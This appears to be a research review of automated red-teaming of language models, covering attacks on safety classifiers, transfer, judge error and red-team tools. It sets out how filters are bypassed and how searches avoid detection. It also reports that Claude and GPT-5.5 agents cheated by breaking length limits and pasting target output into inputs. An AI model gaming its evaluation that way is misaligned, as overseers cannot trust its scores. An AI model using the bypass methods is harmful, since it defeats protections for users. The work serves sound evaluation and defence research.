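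The agent wrote programs that search for attacks, rather than writing the attacks itself. In each cycle it read the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it on GPUs with a fixed amount of computation, and used the outcome to plan the next one. AutoRISE's agent had rewritten an attack program in much the same way, but that program needed only text access.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. A successful attack added 30 tokens to a harmful query so that the model skipped its reasoning and labeled the query safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

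The best earlier method got 19 of the 40 queries (47.5%) past the filter. The researchers ran the agent twice, giving the second run no information from the first, and the best algorithms from the two runs got 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) queries through. In a real product, the chatbot behind the filter may still refuse a query that gets through.

In the second experiment, the agent developed algorithms to find a 15-token input that would make a model print ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can improve only by searching better. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to resist it. The goal was to make the model print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best earlier method succeeded on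 82% of them, even after a standard tuning program had improved its settings.

The agent's search algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, a model the agent had never worked on, but the algorithm still used that model's weights to construct new text for each attack.

*Claudini* also supports the case for internals by comparing the older methods with equal computation. On the random-token task, GCG's average loss across five models was 4.43, compared with 13.01 for RAILS, which uses only likelihoods. Nurlanov and colleagues found a near-tie, but on a different task. Models often begin replies with "Sure", so a random swap has a fair chance of making that opening more likely. They have no tendency to print ten particular random tokens, so nearly every random swap is useless and the gradient probably helps a great deal.

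None of the 33 earlier methods has an attacker model write prompts in plain language, as PAIR does, so the paper can't show that black-box search would have failed against the same targets. Nasr and colleagues had already defeated the same defence with a search that works on the text, though their goals were different.

The results also suggest that attackers need less machine-learning expertise of their own. Most of the agent's progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. In one run, for example, it merged one method's way of smoothing gradients over several steps with another's way of ranking swaps. GCG began as a modest change to AutoPrompt, but making that change in 2023 took people with a background in optimisation. On the random-token task, the agent's sixth algorithm beat the best of 2,500 versions that the tuning program produced from 25 older methods.

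The agent still depended heavily on human research. With only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. Its algorithms were also not the best on every model. On Llama-2-7B, plain GCG had a slightly lower loss than the agent's two best algorithms.

The agents also cheated. Once Claude ran out of real improvements in one run, it made the added text longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky starting points. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could paste the desired output into the input, and the researchers had to forbid this. A criminal could ignore the length limit, but Claude's tricks raised the score on the practice query without helping on new ones, so someone who trusted the score would have kept paying for runs that made no real progress.

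### Attacks made on one model and used on another

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found attacks on open models and used them on closed ones with considerable success. Hofer and colleagues tried this again with injections that GCG had fitted to Qwen3-4B, using only cases where GCG had worked on that model at least once. The table gives success by attempt.

| Model attacked | Injection fitted to one task | Injection fitted to many tasks |
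|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The injections kept much of their effectiveness on models within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on models outside it. When Tree of Attacks could query GPT-5 directly, it succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but at least once in 30% of the pairings. Text access to the target was therefore more useful than full access to a small model from another company.

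Using more computation to attack the open model doesn't necessarily make the attacks work better on other models. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to develop attacks on a very small Qwen model, then tried them on a larger, newer one. As computation increased, success on the larger model rose quickly at first and then levelled off at 15% of goals, although the attacks reached 99% on the small model.

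Some recent papers report much higher rates, mostly against older models. Attacks from *TAO-Attack* (2026) succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their success rates against GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. RAILS succeeded on 83% of goals against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22% against GPT-4 Turbo. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), the best new method succeeded 46.7% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 18.7% against GPT-5, where the earlier attacks in the comparison all scored zero. In many cases, the model had begun to give the harmful answer when a separate filter stopped it.

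An attack's success depends heavily on the source models used to develop it. Gradients from different model families are hard to combine because the families usually divide text into different tokens. RAILS avoids this problem because it needs only a likelihood from each model. When Nurlanov and colleagues added Llama-3 to their source models, success against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12% to 22% of goals. Likelihoods from several models may be more useful than gradients from one for developing attacks that work on other models.

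It also helps to develop attacks on a model that is hard to break. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that attacks made on the better-aligned Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than attacks made on Qwen worked on Llama. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern in attacks written by people. This puts attackers at a disadvantage when their open models are less well defended than the commercial target. Size is a poor guide to whether attacks will transfer. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded within four tries 92% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 8% of the time on a 20-billion-parameter model.

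Gradients are more useful for attacking images than text, and image attacks still transfer fairly well from open models to closed ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) used open image models to alter pictures so that closed models would misidentify them. Its best method succeeded in 17.7% of tests on GPT-5.4, 25.5% on Gemini 3.1 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7.

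### The costs of working through queries

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that fully black-box search had defeated safety classifiers deployed by leading AI companies. The search used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. Text access can therefore be enough even against strong defences, but it may take very many queries.

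Price was a small obstacle in that case, at about $330 and $210, but it can be a larger one when every query makes an expensive model do a long task. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant text in an AI agent's long-term memory. The researchers considered a full search against GPT-5 too expensive, so they developed their attacks on the cheaper GPT-5-mini and reused them on GPT-5. The success rate on GPT-5 ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on how the agent stored its memories. With one kind of memory, attacks that succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini never succeeded on GPT-5.

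Rate limits slow attacks down. At 1,000 requests a minute, 660,000 queries take 11 hours, but at 50 a minute they take more than nine days. Providers can also set separate limits for the most informative requests. *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes an error message that refers to a daily maximum for requests that ask for likelihoods.

Bans are probably a greater problem for most attackers. UK AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from enforcement, and notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. It mainly advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a defence that checks each request separately can't detect that someone is searching for an attack. Both companies have since added protections against this particular attack.

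A black-box search sends every failed attempt to the target's owner, who can study them. If the attacker practises on a copy of the model, the owner sees only the finished attack. Practising on a copy will become more valuable if providers get better at spotting searches, and so will experience of working unnoticed. Security-trained practitioners are more likely to have that experience than people who build models.

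### When knowledge of internals matters

Access to a model's internals helps most when the attacker can download the target. If a company uses an open model without changes, or screens messages with an open filter, attackers can practise on their own copy, where the company can't limit their queries. Against a closed chatbot, the attacker needs an open model similar enough for attacks to transfer. For text, that now seems unlikely unless the open model is from the target's own family.

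Gradients also matter when the attacker needs an exact output, such as a particular command, or when the target refuses so consistently that its replies can't guide the search. If a chatbot gives partial answers and the attacker has a strong attacker model, gradients may not help enough to justify the effort of using them.

Developers have the strongest reason to use internals, because they already have the weights and want to find weaknesses that outsiders might miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% of goals but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. They suggest that the model had learned to resist attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings of odd tokens don't resemble. A team that tested only with PAIR would have seen an improvement and missed the increased vulnerability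 to GCG.

Having a model's weights and knowing how to use them are separate advantages, and coding agents are making the second less valuable. A security-trained tester with a downloadable target model, some GPUs and a good agent can probably now do much of what used to require an optimisation specialist. The tester would still have to notice when the agent was improving its score without improving the attack.

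## What a reported attack success rate measures

All five views of the divide rely partly on attack success rates. A rate depends on the attack, the target, the judge, the number of attempts and the list of goals, so papers can report very different rates for the same attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine ways of measuring success in earlier work on automated red teaming.

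### How often judges are wrong

A judge can err by counting a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or by missing a successful one (a false negative). Chao and colleagues tested six possible judges for PAIR on 100 replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. Three expert annotators labelled the replies, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Judge | Agreement with annotators | False positives | False negatives |
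|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Check for refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

They chose Llama Guard, mainly to avoid false positives. They describe its false-positive rate as the lowest, although their table shows a lower rate for BERT.

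False positives distort the result most when an attack rarely works, because most of the replies are then harmless. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and FP and FN are the judge's two error rates, the expected result is

$$\text{reported rate} = (1-\text{FN})\,\alpha + \text{FP}\,(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose an attack gets one reply for each of 100 goals and truly succeeds on 10. With GPT-4's error rates, the judge would on average detect 9.3 of the 10 successes and wrongly count 14.4 of the other 90 replies as successes. The paper would report a success rate of about 24%, and three in five of its successes would be false. With Llama Guard as the judge, the reported rate would be 12%, which is close to the true 10% only because the false successes roughly offset the real ones it misses. If the attack truly succeeded on 80 goals, the reported rate would be 78% with GPT-4 and 44% with Llama Guard.

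Anyone who knows the error rates can reverse this formula to recover the true rate, but the error rates change from one test to the next. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested the same version of GPT-4 as a judge on other sets of replies.

| Test of GPT-4 as judge | False positives | False negatives | A true 10% becomes |
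|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| JailbreakBench | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* | 5% | 13% | 13% |

Some of this variation is chance. In the PAIR test, 16% is about eight mistakes among roughly 50 harmless replies, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 28%.

Judges also tend to do best on their makers' own tests. The small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained for GPTFuzzer was 96% accurate on 1,540 ChatGPT replies, with 2.7% false positives. GPT-4 was 92% accurate and took 87 minutes, compared with the classifier's 37 seconds. The questions were new to the classifier, but it had trained on the same 77 jailbreak templates. On HarmBench's replies, which came from many models and attacks, it matched human labels only 75% of the time. HarmBench's own judge matched them 93% of the time on those replies but 78% of the time on JailbreakBench's,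 where it had 27% false positives.

A judge can make one target look safer than another even when it is equally accurate on both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes more false positives on the first system and more false negatives on the second.

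Newer judging methods have not removed this problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses three automated evaluators together. On 600 labelled attempts, they had 2.3% false positives but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. They missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model could seem safer on biology than on hacking just because the evaluators miss more biology jailbreaks.

Human labels are not fully reliable either. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers each labelled the same 40 replies. Their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but the two judgments behind it scored lower: 0.54 for whether a reply legitimised the harmful request and 0.63 for whether it enabled the harm. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 replies.

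*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. People read 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437, or 22%, were. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This understates how accurate judges are over a whole test run, because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The judges also sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so agreement among a panel of judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

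### Why a search collects its judge's mistakes

PAIR's judge steers and stops the search as well as scoring the final result.

Suppose the grocer's chatbot never complies with an attack, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of its replies as successful attacks. A single request then has a 2% chance of producing a false success, while a search that sends up to 90 requests has a $1 - 0.98^{90} \approx 84\%$ chance of producing one, if the judge's mistakes are independent.

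In practice, a judge's mistakes are less evenly spread. PAIR made about 9,000 calls to Claude 2.1 with no reported successes, even though Llama Guard had wrongly counted 7% of the harmless replies as successes in the earlier test. Llama Guard evidently seldom makes this mistake with flat refusals. Judges are more likely to make it with replies that go along with the request but reveal nothing harmful, such as a cheerful song about a mystery fruit. A search that builds on whatever scores well will produce more of these replies.

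Mazeika and colleagues object that PAIR and Tree of Attacks use the same judge to guide the search and to score the reported results. HarmBench supplies a second judge for the search and forbids optimising against the scoring judge. This helps only partly, because the second judge also makes 26 of the scoring judge's 41 known mistakes.

Franco's campaign also used separate judges for the two jobs, with a panel to confirm successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which describes the same campaign, reports that one of the three members of an earlier panel confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it reviewed. That member's vote therefore added almost no information. Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand, which is the safest method.

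Elsewhere, the same judge still often guides the attack and scores the result. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their judge affects both the attack's quality and the reported result. They estimate a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 15%, and conclude that their success rates are accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, that holds only for true rates between about 35% and 54%, where the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A true rate of 10% would be reported as 19%.

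Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a lenient judge. Best-of-N resends a request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times in the tests for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In one comparison it appeared to be the best attack, but it came last after the researchers adjusted for the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

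### How repeated attempts change the rate

Even with a perfect judge, more attempts mean a higher success rate. If each independent try has a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1 - 0.98^k$:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

The grocer could report any of three success rates for the same chatbot. The per-query rate is 2%, the share of requests that succeed. The per-goal rate is about 51% if a tester makes 35 tries for each forbidden word. The per-user rate is 87% if each customer wants any one of ten words and tries each ten times.

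The rate per user matters most to the grocer, but papers seldom report it. This rate depends on things outside the model. If the grocer blocks customers after ten failed tries, it falls from 87% to 18% without any change to the chatbot.

Converting a success rate per query into a success rate per goal requires knowing how success varies between goals. Suppose an attack gets a model to say one of ten forbidden words 20% of the time and never gets it to say the other nine. The success rate per query is 2% across the ten words, but even 100 tries per word will get only one of them.

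Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a real model. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama-2 and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

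A 2023 paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG has been criticised for giving the two methods unequal numbers of tries. Its own method got 392 replies per goal and picked the most promising, while GCG got one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Repeating the original request can do nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, using the same requests and a different judge, had reported 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most of the others. A new attack should therefore have to beat repetition with the same number of calls.

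### What three benchmarks count

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) were each intended as a common standard, but they measure different things.

| Benchmark | Goals | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 text goals and 110 with images | A clear attempt at the harmful task, even with errors | Share of attacks that succeed |
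| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful goals, and 100 harmless ones on the same topics | A reply that the judge, Llama-3-70B, classes as a jailbreak | Share of goals reached |
| StrongREJECT | 313 questions | A reply that does not refuse and is specific and convincing | Average score from 0 to 1 |

HarmBench counts a flawed attempt at a harmful task as a successful attack because it is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its ability, so a weak model that tries and fails to write malware has still failed to refuse. Copyright goals are an exception and count only if the model reproduces the protected text. JailbreakBench uses its harmless goals to test whether a model or defence avoids jailbreaks by refusing too much. It also publishes the attack prompts and replies so that other researchers can judge them again.

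StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and any other reply the average of its marks for being specific and convincing:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Suppose the grocer also forbids advice on cutting pineapples, and the chatbot explains how to peel one like a banana. This would count as a success under HarmBench's rules. StrongREJECT might rate the reply 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing, which average to a score of 0.5. A mean score of 0.5 over many questions could come from half the replies scoring 1 and the rest 0, or from every reply scoring 0.5, so it does not show that half the attacks worked.

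Souly and colleagues compared several judges with the median of five people's ratings on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a check for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, and PAIR's judging prompt overstated it by 0.15. HarmBench's judge and their own, StrongREJECT, were each within about 0.02 of the human average.

The limit on the length of the target's reply also affects the success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this limit changed success rates by up to 30% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases. HarmBench allows 512 tokens, whereas the PAIR experiments allowed 150.

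A fixed list of goals makes comparison easier but has its own problems, including repetition. AdvBench, an older set used to test PAIR and many other attacks, has 520 requests, of which 24 ask for the same kind of instructions. An attack that works on that subject is counted as succeeding 24 times.

Some of the requests in such lists are harmless. The 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreak methods included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 31% of the list without any attack, which may be due more to the choice of requests than to the model.

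Training on published attacks may also teach a model to resist the requests in them without making it much safer against new ones. JailbreakBench took 45% of its harmful goals from earlier sets, and it suggests that developers could use the attacks it publishes for safety training. HarmBench reserves 410 of its goals for final tests and forbids tuning attacks or defences on them, but the goals are public, so compliance depends on researchers' honesty.

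Small lists also give imprecise results. At 90% confidence, the margin of error can be nearly 0.05 either way with StrongREJECT's 313 questions, and it is about 0.08 with 100 goals and a success rate near 0.5.

### Whether jailbroken models remain useful

An attack can get past a model's safeguards and still produce a poor answer. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

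*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) tested whether this is still true of stronger models by applying 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The models would have answered these questions anyway, so any drop in accuracy came from lost ability, not refusals. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% under a jailbreak has a relative loss of a quarter.

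Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models tested, had an average relative loss of 33.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. Opus 4.6 lost 2% under the automated search that UK AISI had used against safety classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less useful. They tested only Claude models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of an agent running a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals, some of the jailbreaks caused an average performance loss of 40%.

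The paper provides little information about PAIR or Tree of Attacks, because none of its 28 jailbreaks needed an attacker model to reword the question. It cites a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues that found losses of over 90% on older models for attacks that do. Rewording can change what is being asked. If an attacker model turns a request for tomorrow's pineapple price into a request for a story about a fruit seller, the chatbot may invent a price, and a judge that looks for a price would count this as a success. Nobody seems to have measured whether this loss has also shrunk on the strongest models.

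### Which comparisons survive

A comparison between attacks is most reliable when they are tested with the same goals, judge, number of attempts and reply length, and the difference in their success rates is too large to be explained by the judge's errors. The comparison between PAIR and Tree of Attacks on GPT-4 partly meets these conditions. When people reread the replies, Tree of Attacks still had the higher success rate, but its lead was only about half as large.

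A mediocre judge can be good enough to rank attacks. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) used a judge that agreed with a human annotator only 80% of the time to compare four versions of an image-based attack. When the researchers checked the judge on each version separately, they found that using the human's labels would have moved the four success rates by 2 to 7 percentage points, too little to reverse any of the main rankings.

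Very large differences in success rate within one study are fairly safe to rely on. In Franco's campaign, Tree of Attacks succeeded at least 40 times as often as fixed tricks against Opus 4.8, and the same panel confirmed both methods' successes. Comparing either method's rate with one from another paper would be much riskier.

A single confirmed success proves, without any comparison, that a weakness exists. That may be all a company needs to know before fixing it. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism.

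### What it takes to read these results

Training in machine learning teaches part of what a reader needs to interpret a reported attack success rate. People learn to ask about false positives, keep test data separate, and distrust a score that a system has been optimised to raise. But machine-learning researchers made many of the faulty comparisons, so the training evidently doesn't guarantee that people apply what they learned.

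Security training helps in deciding what to measure. A security specialist would ask who the attacker is, how many tries they get before someone notices, and what they would gain. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow the threat model from security, and want each study to specify its goals, its definition of success and the attacker's resources before it reports a rate.

The rest of their method comes from statistics and measurement theory in the social sciences, which neither profession reliably teaches. Judging some results also takes subject knowledge. *AI Security Leaderboard* had replies labelled by red-teaming experts who were not specialists in the subjects, and a biologist might have disagreed with them about which biology answers were dangerous.

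## Who uses automated attack search, and what training they have

There is more evidence about what attack programs can do than about the people who run them. The largest source on those people is Crucible, a free website where anyone can practise attacking language models. Its owner, Dreadnode, sells red-teaming software.

### The Crucible study

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of Crucible's records, from February 2024 to March 2025, during which 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. A typical challenge was to make a chatbot reveal a secret string it had been instructed to protect. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send the requests, and Crucible supplied sample code for such programs.

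The table counts each user's work on one challenge as one case.

| How the user worked | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Of these, automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Of these, automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |

Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, so most users who solved a challenge had failed many times first. In one challenge, the chatbot could read a database but had to keep one table secret. A user's program sent 613 variations of a request without success. In reply to the 614th, the chatbot refused the request but also printed the secret contents. In another challenge, someone working by hand got the secret on the twelfth try by pretending to play a riddle game.

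Mulla and colleagues found automation in 5.2% of cases (347 of roughly 6,630) and describe it as rare, but they call this figure a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another. The share of users who ever automated could be as high as 21%, if each did so on only one challenge.

Automated sessions must also account for a higher share of attempts. Manual sessions averaged 8.0 attempts, or about 152,000 in total, which leaves about 62,000 attempts (29%) for automated ones. The paper's average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right, because the 868 automated sessions would then contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset.

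### Why the automated cases did better

Users chose for themselves whether to automate, so the comparison doesn't show that automation caused the difference.

The difficulty of the challenges explains almost none of the gap between automated and manual success rates. If the automated cases had succeeded at the manual rate for each challenge, about 48% would have succeeded, nearly the same as the manual average. Automated cases had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, although many challenges had only a few automated cases.

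Skill is harder to rule out as an explanation, because people who can write a program to attack a chatbot may also be better at attacking one by hand. Mulla and colleagues report which countries the users connected from but not what training they had, so nobody can separate the effect of the program from the effect of the user's skill using the published results.

Persistence probably accounts for part of the difference too, because of how the researchers identified automation. They grouped a user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes, and classified the sessions in three stages:

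1. Fixed rules labelled the clearest cases. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated. A session with ten or fewer counted as manual.
2. A classifier looked for signs of automation in the remaining sessions, such as a large number of requests and regular timing.
3. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the suspicious sessions. If either thought a session was automated, it counted as automated.

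Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably labels some manual sessions as automated. It can also miss programs that succeed quickly, since a script that gets the secret on its third request would normally be labeled manual. The automated group therefore contains many of the people who kept trying, and more attempts give a better chance of success whether a person or a program writes them.

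The comparison is also biased against automation. Someone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so the automated cases include many where manual attempts had already failed. This may be why users who combined the two approaches did worse than those who only automated. It also helps explain why manual successes took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes.

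The study is a poor test of PAIR or Tree of Attacks because it counts anything from a script that tries a list of words to an evolutionary search as "automation", and most of its targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo or open models of similar age. Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result. Its product offers more than 100 attacks, and its *Attacks Reference* lists PAIR, Tree of Attacks and GPTFuzzer among them.

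### Interviews with people who attack models

Interviews give a better idea of people's backgrounds, but they don't show how common each background is. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Their job titles included research scientist, software engineer, game designer, artist and inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had not studied beyond high school. The only title clearly from computer security was penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems.

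Inie and colleagues started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others, so the sample leaves out people who kept their attacks to themselves, as most criminals presumably would. The study also concentrated on attacks that people write by hand. PAIR did not appear until October 2023, so the interviews show who was attacking models before automated search became easy to use.

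*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, much as a reinforcement-learning researcher would. The other two treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text.

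One interviewee trained in machine learning disliked research on rewriting prompts because it seemed to contribute little to the technology. If many of this person's colleagues agree, people with that training may be leaving some of this research to others, even when they would be good at it.

The sample is weak evidence of how many security-trained people do this work. The researchers looked for candidates on websites where people share datasets and papers, and excluded projects about security exploits or code generation. They found 107 suitable people and invited 76. Sixteen of those invited worked in industry, and three of them agreed to take part. Company red teams usually work confidentially, so a study that recruits from public datasets will mostly find academics.

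### Three packaged tools

The three tools described here are free, and their makers want people without a research background to use them. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) say in *garak* that their tool should let non-experts quickly check a model for particular weaknesses. They note that many security teams have no experience building or training AI systems, and that skilled practitioners were already scarce in 2024.

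NVIDIA maintains garak, a scanner with more than 190 probes that each test for one kind of failure. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to nmap and Metasploit, which security testers use to examine networks and exploit software. Microsoft's PyRIT is a library of parts that a programmer assembles into an attack. In promptfoo, made by a company of the same name, "plugins" write the test requests and "strategies" turn them into attacks.

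| Tool | Search methods | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|
| garak | PAIR, Tree of Attacks, GCG, and an attacker model trained on past successes | The target and the probes, plus an attacker model and a judge for live search |
| PyRIT | PAIR, Tree of Attacks, GCG, GPTFuzzer, and Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation | The goal, target, attacker model, judge and attack |
| promptfoo | Iterative refinement, tree search, GCG, Crescendo, and the company's own search agents | The application's purpose, the plugins, the strategies and the number of tests |

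Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) argue in *PyRIT* that the library of that name makes it easier for security researchers to run attacks from the machine-learning literature. They demonstrated the library on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password and gets harder to fool at each of ten levels. With GPT-4o as the attacker model, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels.

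For the demonstration, Lopez Munoz and colleagues had to write the code that connected PyRIT to the game and the code that recognised a password. GPT-4o, the attacker model, wrote the messages, but they gave it a paragraph of tactics that included what story to tell and how to disguise the password.

Large companies use these tools too. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo and said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's products. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say how many of those companies run live searches or who runs them.

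### What the default settings do

The default scan in garak reuses prompts that Tree of Attacks produced earlier and does not adapt them to the new target's replies. Garak's documentation shows that the live versions of PAIR and Tree of Attacks run only if the user selects them. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* also uses stored prompts from Tree of Attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, although it includes garak's trained attacker model as well.

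A practical reason for this is that a live search needs two extra models, an attacker and a judge, and the judge has to be good. When a user switches the search on, the attacker is Ministral 8B, a small open model, and the judge is GPT-5 nano. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, Tree of Attacks almost never worked with a weak judge. GPT-5 nano may be a much better judge than the model that failed there, but a user should check a sample of its verdicts before trusting them.

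Users cannot tell what a program will do from the name of its method alone. The settings for PyRIT come from Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack*, which, like garak, treats PAIR as a special case of Tree of Attacks.

| Version of PAIR | Streams | Rounds | Revisions per attempt | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 30 | 3 | 1 | No |
| PyRIT's defaults | 3 | 5 | 1 | No |
| garak's listed defaults | 2 | 10 | 4 | Yes |

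PyRIT's version of PAIR makes at most 15 calls to the target, compared with 90 in the original. It also runs a few long conversations, whereas Chao and colleagues found that many short ones worked better. If garak applies the values in its documentation, its version of PAIR is closer to Tree of Attacks. Three people could run three different searches against the same chatbot and each report that PAIR failed, and only someone who knew the method would think to compare the settings.

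The user must also know what to test for. If the grocer ran garak's default scan on its chatbot, the probes would check for slurs, malware and false claims in its output, but not for "pineapple", because only the grocer knows about the ban. CSET noted after DEF CON 2024 that a framework can save a tester tedious work, but the tester still has to decide which failures matter.

Interpreting the results takes some knowledge of language models too. In one of NVIDIA's examples, ChatGPT fails many more of the tests that hide instructions in an encoding than an older, weaker model does. The older model may have been unable to read most of the encodings. A security tester who looked only at the failure rates might conclude that the older model was safer.

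Promptfoo recommends two strategies for most users, to simplify the choice of attack. Its *Red Team Strategies* also estimates that tree search increases the success rate by 60% to 80%, simple encodings by 20% to 30% and GCG by at most 10%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they cannot hold for every target. In Franco's campaign, encodings almost never worked against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

### A security consultant's test

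*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security company NVISO, shows what a security-trained user can bring to one of these tools. In its worked example, a consultant built a deliberately weak chatbot that could check the weather, fetch company documents and send email. Ordinary users were allowed only to check the weather. The chatbot's instructions included each user's permissions, but no code enforced them, so anyone who got the model to ignore them could get the documents.

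The consultant chose three promptfoo plugins for access control, which test whether people can do or see things without permission. Two of them look for flaws that web security testers have sought for years. One tests for a missing check on who may perform an action, and the other for a missing check on who may open a particular file. Someone trained only in machine learning might have tested for offensive language instead and missed the problem.

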